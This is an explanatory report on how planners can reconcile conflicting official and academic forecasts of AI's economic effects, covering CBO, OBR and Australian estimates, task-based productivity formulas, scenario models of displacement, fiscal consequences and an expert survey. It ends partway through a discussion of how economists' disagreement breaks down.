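# Reconciling contradictory official forecasts when planning for transformative AI

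## What official forecasts of AI's economic effects are

Official forecasts of AI's economic effects are public bodies' published estimates of how much AI will change output, employment, prices and public finances. Governments use them in ordinary planning. A budget office needs a growth rate to estimate the next decade's tax revenue, and a regional government needs some idea of which jobs to train people for. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), an AI Frontiers commentary that collects academic, commercial and official forecasts, gives a range of 0.1% to 30% added to annual growth over a decade. Legislators still pass budgets and set pension obligations, and each of these decisions in effect relies on one of the forecasts.

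### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes growth, work and incomes on the scale of the industrial revolution, or faster. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) contrast this term, which describes effects, with artificial general intelligence, which means a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can do. A very capable system that few firms adopted would not be transformative.

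The foundation Open Philanthropy adopted the term "transformative AI" in 2016 to describe what its AI grants were for, and found that people kept underestimating how large a change it meant. Muehlhauser tried to correct this in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* by charting six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those from the Black Death and both world wars. By that standard, a technology that gave a country one very good decade would fall well short of transformative.

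One threshold for transformative AI that Brynjolfsson and colleagues list is output growth of at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the industrial-age average. The same three economists later proposed a lower threshold, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports: growth in total factor productivity (TFP, output per combined unit of labour and capital) of at least three to five times the historical rate. That threshold depends heavily on which historical rate is used. In Britain, TFP grew 1.3% a year in the three decades before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.2% a year after it, according to *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official budget forecaster. Five times the earlier rate is 6.5% a year, which would be extraordinary, but five times the later rate is 1%, slower than before the crisis.

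### Who forecasts, and what for

Budget offices have the most direct need for forecasts, because a budget has to assume a growth rate. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for the US Congress, forecasts the economy each year and uses the forecast to calculate revenue, spending and deficits for the current year and the next ten. According to CBO, Congress uses the result to judge whether a proposed law triggers its budget enforcement rules. The OBR's main legal duty is to report on whether Britain's public finances are sustainable, and it must also assess whether the government is likely to meet its own fiscal targets. The main target applies to a single year, so the OBR has to produce a precise figure for something very uncertain. In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, the OBR forecasts that the government will meet that target by £15 billion. It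 also calculates that borrowing could be £50 billion lower if productivity growth is half a percentage point above forecast, or £40 billion higher if it is half a point below.

Finance ministries both receive forecasts and make them. The British Treasury received the OBR's final pre-Budget figures on 18 September 2026, settled its tax and spending measures over the following weeks, and sent them to the OBR so that it could rerun the forecast with them included. The US administration publishes its own growth expectations, separate from CBO's.

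Central banks care about AI because it may change how much an economy can produce before prices start to rise, and how many people have work. The introduction to the San Francisco Fed's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk by Korinek, links AI to the Federal Reserve's legal duties of stable prices and full employment.

Statistical agencies mostly measure what has already happened, but some also make projections. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year employment projections by occupation, which colleges and careers advisers use, and the OBR starts its long-run work from the population projections of the Office for National Statistics. International organisations forecast in order to advise. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a staff note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives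 the quality of the Fund's advice to its member countries as the reason for studying AI. Regional governments seldom model a whole economy. They more often adjust national figures for local industries and use the result to decide which courses to fund.

### Forecast, projection, scenario, baseline

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, with or without probabilities. In October 2026 the OBR forecast that the British economy would grow by about 1% in 2027. It describes its central forecast as the mid-point of a wide range, and gives a one-in-five chance of growth above 2¼% and a similar chance that the economy shrinks. Those odds are based on the size of past forecast errors, assuming future errors will be similar. That assumption is reasonable for energy prices or recessions, but less reliable for a technology that might affect growth in an unprecedented way.

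A projection is a calculation of what would happen if stated assumptions held, whether or not anyone expects them to hold. The OBR projects British public debt over fifty years, assuming that tax and spending policy stays as it is and TFP grows 1.0% a year. In this projection, debt is on a clearly unsustainable path by the late 2040s. The OBR thinks future governments would almost certainly act before that happened, and warns that such paths "should not be seen as forecasts".

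A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually without a probability. At an IMF workshop in December 2025, about fifty participants worked through two scenarios. In both, AI can do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In one, regulation, skills shortages and public resistance slow its spread; in the other, firms adopt it quickly almost everywhere and many workers lose their jobs. The participants considered how each would affect growth, trade, banks and migration, first with policy unchanged and then with governments responding.

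A baseline is the single central path on which an official budget or plan rests. The best-known example is CBO's, which shows the budget assuming that current tax and spending laws generally stay in place. An archived CBO page states that the agency's baseline projections "are not intended to predict budgetary or economic outcomes". But the growth rate in the baseline comes from CBO's economic forecast, which, as CBO (2026) notes, includes faster productivity growth as generative AI spreads. The baseline therefore combines a budget projection under current law with a forecast of the economy, and a reader who wants to know what CBO expects has to separate the two. The term is no clearer elsewhere. Barhoumi and colleagues call the slower of their two futures the "baseline scenario", in a note that also concludes there is no single baseline AI future for policymakers to assume.

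These distinctions matter because two projections with different assumptions can both be right. When the OBR reran its fifty-year calculation with TFP growth of 1.3%, debt ended about 120% of GDP lower than in the central case. With growth of 0.2%, debt rose almost two and a half times as fast as in the central case. Much academic work on AI also depends on its assumptions. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) describes a 2025 conference that instructed contributors to assume that a very powerful AI exists and work out what follows for their own field, so their papers cannot contradict a CBO baseline.

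CBO expects US growth of 1.8% a year through 2036, while the administration expects 3.0%, according to a summary by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Part of the gap may come from different assumptions, since administrations customarily forecast as if their own programme will become law. The forecasts still conflict for an official who has to base a budget on one of them.

### Growth rates and what they compound to

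Productivity is output per unit of input. Labour productivity is output per worker, or per hour of work. TFP counts capital as well as labour, so it captures the growth that remains after allowing for extra workers and extra machines. Economists usually split growth up like this:

growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

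In the OBR's fifty-year baseline, labour productivity grows 1.4% a year and TFP only 1.0%, because capital per worker also grows. Two forecasters therefore disagree if one expects AI to add half a point to TFP growth and the other expects it to add half a point to labour productivity growth, although a newspaper might report their forecasts identically.

"Half a point" there means half a percentage point. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If growth rises from 1.8% to 1.9%, it rises by 0.1 percentage points, but the growth rate is more than 5% higher than before.

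Because growth compounds, small differences in growth rates add up over time, and large ones soon produce economies of very different sizes. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. At that rate, an economy of size 100 would reach 101.8 after one year, 103.6 after two, and about 120 after ten (100 × 1.018¹⁰).

| Annual growth | Size after ten years, from 100 |
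|---|---|
| 1.8% | about 120 |
| 1.9% (0.1 points added) | about 121 |
| 2.6% (0.8 points added) | about 129 |
| 15% | about 405 |

The additions correspond to real estimates, with some caveats. CBO's 1.8% already includes a 0.1-point effect from AI, so the second row shows the result of adding another 0.1 points. The 0.8 is the upper end of what the OBR thought AI might add to annual productivity growth within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). The OBR expected most of the effect in the second half of the decade, and if the whole 0.8 points arrived only in year six, the economy would reach about 124 instead of 129. Growth of 15% is comparable to the explosive academic scenarios, one of which reaches 18% a year.

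Confusing yearly rates with ten-year totals is an easy and serious mistake. AI Frontiers compares the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.71% gain in US productivity over ten years with Anton Korinek's figure of 18% annual growth, and calls the difference 25-fold. Acemoglu's gain is only about 0.07 percentage points a year, so the gap is roughly 250-fold. Even this comparison is rough, because Acemoglu's figure is AI's contribution to productivity, while Korinek's is the growth of the whole economy.

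For a treasury, 129 instead of 120 means about 8% more income to tax in the tenth year, and 405 means more than three times as much income. Revenue need not rise in proportion, however. The OBR warns that AI could move income from wages to profits, which Britain taxes less, and participants in the IMF workshop expected labour tax revenue to shrink while social spending rose. CBO's routine tests of its baseline consider much smaller changes. In April 2026, CBO (2026) analysed four less favourable economic scenarios separately, and the worst added $379 billion to a projected ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion, an increase of under 2%.

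### Measuring how wrong a forecast was

The outturn is what actually happened, as later measured. For example, the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares forecasts of UK government borrowing in the financial year 2024–25 with the outturn of £152 billion. The OBR had forecast £85 billion in March 2023 and £87 billion in March 2024. Calculated from unrounded figures, these forecasts were too low by £66 billion and £65 billion.

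The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction, and here it is £65.5 billion. Bias is the average miss, counting direction. A forecaster who is £10 billion too high one year and £10 billion too low the next has an MAE of £10 billion and no bias. Both of the OBR's forecasts were too low, but two misses about a single year are far too few to show that it tends to forecast too low. Part of the error also arose because the government decided in autumn 2024 to raise departmental spending, and the OBR bases its forecasts on the policy in force at the time.

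Forecasts have correlated errors when they tend to miss in the same direction on the same occasions. Averaging helps to the extent that errors offset one another. The average of the OBR's two forecasts is £86 billion, which is about £66 billion short, so averaging gained nothing. If the second forecast had been £65 billion too high, the average would have been within £1 billion of the actual figure. Public bodies that take their AI estimates from the same few studies are likely to be wrong together.

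A public body faced with forecasts that disagree has to decide how to combine them, and what to do when combining them fails. A plain average often does as well as elaborate weights. But the average of 120 and 405 is about 262, and a budget written for an economy of that size would suit neither forecast.

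## What the official forecasts say and which assumptions separate them

Official estimates of AI's effect come in different units. The CBO publishes a yearly addition to productivity growth. Australia's Productivity Commission published a sum of money, and the Australian Treasury publishes a total growth rate that includes AI's effect without separating it out. Comparing or averaging these figures requires converting them to a common unit, which is impossible for some of them.

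### The official estimates in one unit

The most useful common unit is the percentage points that AI adds to yearly productivity growth. CBO's estimate, already in that unit, is 0.1 points a year from 2026 to 2036, as AEI reports, for total factor productivity (TFP) in the nonfarm business sector, which covers most of the private economy. Fortune (2026) reports the cumulative effect as output 1% higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI.

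Other forces in the same forecast have a larger effect than AI. CBO (2026) projects that growth in potential output, meaning what the economy can produce without overheating, will slow from 2.1% a year in 2026–30 to 1.8% in 2031–36. That drop is three times AI's 0.1-point contribution. CBO tries to place its projections in the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so the 0.1 doesn't show how wide that range is. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, would assume "a bigger boost" today, according to Columbia Gorge News, but doubts that anybody can know.

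The July 2026 report from Britain's OBR gives optimistic estimates of up to 0.8 points a year and cautious ones of under 0.2, both taken from outside research. A footnote cites papers by Daron Acemoglu, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and by economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries.

The OBR's own baseline moves much less. TFP growth rises by 0.2 points, from 0.8% a year at the end of the current five-year forecast to 1.0% ten years later, which the OBR attributes to the fading effect of Brexit and the growing effect of AI. The OBR's optimistic scenario, with TFP growth of 1.3%, repeats the growth rate of the pre-crisis decades and is not based on any study of AI. An AI boost of 0.8 points would take growth well above even that scenario. The pessimistic scenario is 0.8 points below the baseline. In October 2026 the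 OBR left its TFP forecast for 2030 unchanged at 0.8%.

Australia's Treasury expects productivity to grow 1.2% a year on average, with AI responsible for only a fraction of that, according to its 2026 Intergenerational Report, a long-range outlook for the economy and budget. The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026), an opinion piece by Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, counts 478 mentions of AI in the report and notes that productivity was growing at the same rate ten years ago. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, made what it called a "back of the envelope" calculation in 2025 that AI would add A$26 billion to A$116 billion to output in ten years' time. That is 1.0% to 4.3% of a A$2.7 trillion economy, or roughly 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of growth a year.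 The true rates would be slightly lower, because the economy will be larger by then.

An IMF range of 0.1 to 0.8 points of growth a year is in circulation, but the staff note by Barhoumi and colleagues concludes that policymakers have no single baseline to assume. Filiz Unsal, the OECD's deputy director of economic policy and research, told The Financial Express that an AI productivity surge that also raised employment would cut public debt across member countries by 10 points from the roughly 150% of output that the OECD expects in 2036. Nobody can convert that estimate into a growth rate without knowing the tax, spending and interest assumptions behind it.

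| Body | Date | Published figure | Horizon | Points AI adds to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | February 2026 | 0.1 points on TFP growth | 2026–36 | 0.1 |
| OBR, studies it cites | July 2026 | Under 0.2 to 0.8 points on productivity growth | About ten years | Under 0.2 to 0.8 |
| OBR, baseline | July 2026 | TFP growth of 1.0% a year, all causes | To 2075–76 | Not separable |
| Australian Productivity Commission | 2025 | A$26–116 billion of extra output | Ten years | About 0.1 to 0.4 |
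| Australian Treasury | September 2026 | Productivity growth of 1.2% a year, all causes | Long run | Not separable |
| IMF staff | 2026 | Two scenarios, no single baseline | Early 2030s | None |
| OECD | 2026 | Public debt 10 points of output lower | 2036 | Not convertible |
| US administration | 2026 | Output growth of 3.0% a year, all causes | Ten years | Not separable |

Even the figures in the last column are only roughly comparable. CBO's 0.1 is for TFP, while the Productivity Commission's monetary estimate is for output, which also includes the effect of any extra capital AI brings. The official figures that can be converted to annual rates range from about 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. The highest is about eight times the lowest, but all of them imply an economy growing at a familiar pace.

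### One formula, two answers

Two of the papers that the OBR cites use the same formula and reach answers ten times apart. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web tool from a research centre on inequality and work, sets their inputs side by side. People often describe the formula as a product of three things: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, the share of those tasks where firms adopt it, and the saving on each. The full version has a fourth:

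TFP gain = exposed share of output × share worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

In Acemoglu's estimate, tasks that AI could do or help with make up 20 of every 100 units of output. Over the next ten years, firms find it profitable to use AI on only 23% of those tasks, which account for 4.6 units. AI saves 27% of labour costs on them, and labour is about 53.5% of the cost of the work, so total cost falls by 27% × 53.5%, or 14.4%. Since 14.4% of 4.6 is 0.66, the economy can make the same output with 0.66% fewer resources, which means TFP is 0.66% higher.

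Aghion and Bunel run the same steps with larger numbers.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of output | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

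The roughly tenfold gap comes from four smaller differences that multiply. Aghion and Bunel's figure is 3.0 times Acemoglu's for exposure, 2.2 times for the share worth automating, 1.5 times for the cost saving and 1.07 times for the labour share, which together make a little over 10. Putting only their exposure figure into Acemoglu's calculation gives a gain of 2.0%. Changing only the share worth automating gives 1.4%, only the cost saving 1.0%, and only the labour share 0.71%, which happens to be the Acemoglu figure that AI Frontiers quotes. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, exposure accounts for nearly half of the disagreement, the share worth automating for a third and the cost saving for about a sixth.

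The dispute looks tractable because two economists who differ tenfold on growth differ by at most a factor of three on anything they could measure. Moderate errors also compound, so someone who is 50% too high on each of the first three inputs ends up more than three times too high on the answer.

Even with accurate inputs, the formula counts only savings on tasks that people already do. It leaves out new kinds of work, faster research, and the extra machines and buildings that firms buy once AI makes them more profitable. It also doesn't estimate effects on jobs.

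Overlap between sources is a more immediate problem for a public body. The OBR cites both Acemoglu's paper and Aghion and Bunel's for its range, so an official who averaged that range with the two papers' figures would count both studies twice and might take the result for agreement among three sources.

### A model with displaced workers

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger model that includes some of what the formula lacks. It is a working paper, not an official forecast, and was published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. The five economists state that the views are their own, and they attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how powerful AI is expected to be, though the mildest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate.

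In the model, the economy consists of many separate tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. A person or a machine does each task, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so cheap contract reviews do not make up for a shortage of electricians. This keeps the work AI cannot do valuable and limits how much growth automation can generate.

Each scenario then sets a path for AI to 2030. Three of the settings correspond to the formula's first three inputs: how much work AI can affect, how much of that work people do with AI, and how much more productive that work becomes. All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, that AI can affect 14% of work and people use it on a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all tasks. By 2030 that share reaches 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. Acemoglu's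 inputs imply 4.6% after ten years.

Who gains also depends on two other assumptions: the fraction of AI work that runs without a person, and the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates. In the modest scenario, one new task appears for every two that AI automates, which is about the US rate since 1987. In the extreme scenario, no new tasks appear.

To model job loss, Korinek and colleagues divide the labour force into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, 62% of American employment) and everything else, from construction to care. In the model, AI directly affects only the cognitive group. When it takes over their tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers at the going wage. Wages adjust slowly, closing half of the gap each year, so in the meantime some people lose their jobs and have to look in the other group. Even in normal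 times, searching outside one's own group is only 17% as effective as searching within it, and the extreme scenario lowers this to 4%. Employers in the other occupations also need time to create posts. Unemployment is the number of people cognitive occupations have let go minus the number other occupations have taken on.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
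| Share of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI work that runs without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Output growth over the latest year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

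In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of it is 45% instead of 60%. Workers as a whole therefore earn about what they would have earned without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Pay is 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than it would have been and 34% higher in other occupations. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

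The 15.4% is growth in 2030 alone, the last year of the simulation, and planners should not extrapolate it over a decade. The simulation stops there largely because robots do not advance in it, which keeps physical work out of AI's reach. Some of the model's omissions understate AI's effects in the extreme scenario. AI speeds up research, but the stock of ideas ends only 0.6% higher, because physical experiments hold research back and the model leaves out important feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound. Other omissions understate the harm to workers. Losing a job does not make people in the model cut spending, so layoffs cannot lead to further layoffs, and a displaced manager who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage on the first day.

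### Where the forecasts part ways

Most of the gap between 0.07 points a year and 15% growth comes from different assumptions about what AI can do, how fast people adopt it, and how the economy reacts, and from differences in what the forecasts measure.

Capability covers both the range of tasks AI can help with and the size of the gain on each. Acemoglu's 20% and Aghion and Bunel's 60% are competing estimates of the range, and the size of the gain is just as disputed. In field trials and at leading firms, AI has made tasks 35% to 57% more productive, and Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from those gains. An estimate based on people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, implies that the tasks in them go about five times faster. People probably bring a chatbot the tasks it does best, so this figure is a poor guide to the average task, but the field trials measure older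 models and nobody has run them on everything that AI can now do. The inputs in the two 2024 papers are older still, and each improvement in the models makes the low ones harder to defend. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, cites research finding that better algorithms alone make AI models three times more efficient each year.

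Slow adoption can limit the effect of even a very capable system. The OBR cites Office for National Statistics figures in which 30% of British businesses reported using some kind of AI in September 2026, twice the share of two years earlier. But a firm counts as an adopter even if it uses AI on only one task. For this reason Korinek and colleagues set actual use in the United States at 10% of the work AI can affect, although 18% of American firms, with about a third of all employees, were using it in late 2025. Older technologies took decades to spread, and whether AI does too depends on managers, regulators and customers as much as on the technology.

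Even if everyone agreed about AI itself, they would still disagree about economic structure. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with the same AI but different assumptions about how easily the economy can add capital. If capital is slow to arrive, output in 2030 is 21% above the path without AI and the average wage is 9% below it. If capital is in unlimited supply, output is 43% higher and the average wage is 30% higher. Changing how fast wages adjust makes an equally large difference. If cognitive workers' wages are fully flexible, they fall 42% and unemployment among those workers stays at 2.6%. If their wages barely move, 24% of them are out of work. A treasury that expected wages to fall would prepare for lower income tax receipts, while one that expected unemployment to rise would prepare for benefit claims.

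The fourth disagreement is about units, and some of it is only apparent. A change in TFP tends to become a larger change in output once firms have invested in response, though how much larger depends on the model. In the OBR's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, the effect on productivity is a third to a half bigger than the effect on TFP that causes it. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP is 3.1% higher in 2030 and output is 8.3% higher, more than two and a half times as much, because automation itself requires capital. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% is a bolder forecast than that 8.3% when both are measured in the same unit. The MIT Stone Center converts them to TFP per year and gets 0.68 points for Aghion and Bunel against 0.51 for the substantial scenario.

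The level of productivity and its growth rate are just as easy to mix up. A Federal Reserve paper by Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto, described in Fortune (2025), compares generative AI with earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it spread, after which output per hour stayed permanently higher but no longer grew faster. The paper's most likely case for generative AI is a noteworthy contribution to the level of productivity. If AI adds 0.8 percentage points a year to growth for ten years and then stops, output ends up about 8% higher permanently. If it does so for thirty years, output ends up 27% higher. The estimates of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel cover only ten years, and the MIT Stone Center notes that its yearly rates do not apply beyond the period they come from. Long-term budget projections need a rate for those later years, but CBO,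 which projects US debt to 2056, has not published a figure for AI's effect after 2036.

### What current data can and cannot settle

So far the data look like the modest scenario. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their work in June 2026, find small and mixed effects on the American labour market. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the rise began before generative AI spread. They find clearer effects on investment, with sharply higher spending on data centres, and on the prices of memory chips and other data centre parts, which have risen enough to push up headline inflation.

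An effect of AI on employment would probably show first among young workers, since firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people. Carollo and colleagues report evidence of some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Korinek and colleagues report that research on starting wages in the jobs most exposed to AI is mixed. A modest effect on new entrants is compatible with almost any forecast, because it might be the start of a large displacement or all there will be.

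British sector figures are no clearer. Annual growth in output per worker in information and communication rose from 5.6% in 2016–19 to 7.6% between late 2024 and mid-2026. In professional and scientific services, it rose from 1.1% to 3.7%. Those increases could reflect AI, but growth also rose from 1.1% to 3.2% in hotels and restaurants, where AI can have done little so far, and fell from 2.5% to 0.3% in finance. The OBR warns that sector data over such short periods are highly volatile.

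Measurement error is also large compared with the effect in question. In 2026 the Office for National Statistics changed how it estimates hours worked, which raised its estimate of British growth in output per hour over 2010–24 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year, mostly because people had taken more leave than the older method showed. That revision is six times the effect CBO expects from AI. If the low forecasts are right, AI's effect won't be visible in the national productivity figures for years, and an apparent rise of a few tenths of a point could easily disappear in the next revision.

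Even the high forecasts do not predict much visible change yet. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios differ by a few tenths of a percent of output before mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. All three imply a quiet labour market in 2026, so seeing one would be very little evidence against the extreme scenario. Carollo and colleagues find small effects in the data so far, but they think AI is likely to have large and persistent effects on productivity and expect most of the transition to come later.

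Data on the inputs would help sooner. A statistical agency could already measure the share of work done with AI, the gain on each task and the time a displaced worker needs to find a new job, and each should change before output does. AI affects 1.4% of work at the start of both scenarios, and by 2030 it affects 4% in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one. That gap should open early enough for a survey to detect it.

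### What the gap means for public debt

The two official US forecasts project deficits moving in opposite directions. In CBO's baseline, the deficit grows from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036, and federal debt rises from 101% of GDP to 120%. The administration, which expects 3% growth, projects that the deficit will halve over ten years. Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), an opinion article, attributes a significant part of that growth assumption to AI. Higher tariffs and lower interest rates also explain part of the difference between the two forecasts, so it does not measure the effect of AI alone.

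CBO's figures imply a GDP of about $46 trillion in 2036, and CBO expects the government to collect 17.8% of it. If AI made output 7% higher by then instead of 1%, and revenue stayed at the same share of GDP, the government would collect about half a trillion dollars more that year, or a sixth of the projected deficit. This rough estimate leaves out any change in spending or interest.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), a paper from the Brookings Institution think tank, simulates how AI would affect the federal budget over ten years. In its simulation, an ordinary productivity boom, of a size seen once in a generation, would cut the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. Bove (2026), reporting on the paper, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion by 2036.

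Harris and colleagues give five reasons why an AI boom might be worth much less to the Treasury. Better medicine lets people live longer and so draw more in pensions and health care. Some displaced workers need income support. Income moves from wages to profits, which the government taxes more lightly. Faster growth tends to raise interest rates, and with them the cost of the existing debt. Rivalry with other countries over AI may push up defence spending. Together these could offset more than half of the gain. CBO projects a $3.1 trillion deficit in 2036. The full gain would reduce it to around $0.9 trillion, and half the gain would reduce it to about $2 trillion, roughly what it is today.

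Harris and colleagues found that GDP growth had by far the largest effect on the deficit of all the variables they tested. Official bodies also disagree most about GDP growth, and refining the other assumptions will not improve a budget much if it starts from the wrong growth rate.

Economists at Yale reached a similar result with a simpler model, using inputs from a survey of economists and technologists (Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026). If productivity grows 2.5% a year without mass unemployment, federal debt levels off as a share of the economy. If many people lose their jobs and the government supports them, the budget still improves, but by less.

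Both exercises depend on what governments do with the money. Elmendorf co-wrote a paper on the same question and, according to Columbia Gorge News, warns that its budget gain assumes the government does nothing about the disruption, which Elmendorf does not expect. A finance ministry that counted the extra revenue in its baseline but planned no support for displaced workers would be using a high-growth forecast for income and a low-displacement forecast for spending. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, high growth and high displacement occur together.

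## What expert surveys and past AI forecasts show about the disagreement

The official forecasts rest on different assumptions about AI and about how an economy responds to it. Published models usually differ in both, so comparing them rarely shows which matters more. A survey can separate the two by asking everyone to forecast growth under the same assumptions about AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute.

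### A survey that held AI progress fixed

Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts for the American economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and half at think tanks and similar organizations. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate prediction, and most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

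The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. About 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished it. The economists who finished were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by region and experience, but this doesn't correct for other differences between the experts who were willing to spend that long on AI forecasts and those who weren't.

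Respondents first forecast the economy as they really expected it to develop. They then forecast it again under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all five-day software jobs, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
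- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and cuts years of research to months or days.

A capability counts only if AI matches a person on cost and reliability. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how much firms would use it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%. The table gives each group's median forecasts.

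| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| – if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| – if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| TFP growth a year, 2045–49 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| – if AI progress is rapid | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
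| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| – if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% in early 2025. It falls when people give up looking.

The economists expect TFP to grow 1.2% a year in 2025–29, or 2.0% if AI progress is rapid. CBO's average for the same years is 0.8%. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% forecast for GDP growth with nine government and private forecasts, which cluster around 2%. Eight are lower, and the US administration's is higher.

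No group's median comes near the 30% growth that some economists use as a threshold for transformative AI, even if machines outperform people at most tasks. In their written explanations, the economists cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, shortages of power and chips, and an ageing population. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the fifth of respondents who expected the fastest growth mostly wrote about scientific breakthroughs, and some of them doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure.

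The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues differs from these answers much more in unemployment and growth than in AI use. Under rapid progress, the economists expect generative AI to assist 24% of working hours in 2030. In the extreme scenario, 30% of all work is done with AI, mostly without a person involved. The economists expect 6% unemployment in 2030, compared with 11.9% in the extreme scenario. Growth that year in the extreme scenario is more than four times the economists' five-year average.

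Much of the disagreement between the economists and official forecasters about labor force participation has nothing to do with AI. CBO expects a rate of 62.1% in the late 2040s, almost four points above the economists' 58.3%. But the economists expect only 59.2% even if AI progress is slow, so roughly three-quarters of the gap would remain in that scenario. AI accounts for a larger part of the fall if progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues estimate AI's effect by subtracting the rapid-progress forecast (55.0%) from the slow-progress one (59.2%), which gives 4.2 points, or around 10 million people. They caution that worlds with fast and slow AI progress probably differ in other ways too.

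### What the economists disagree about

Averages hide how far apart the respondents are and how unsure each of them is. Karger and colleagues therefore asked for a low, middle and high forecast on the main questions, fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, and pooled the distributions. They then split the total spread (the variance) into four parts. For growth in 2025–29, economists' answers divide like this:

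| Source of spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given how fast AI progresses | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, given how fast AI progresses | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about how fast AI will progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how fast AI will progress | 0.3% |

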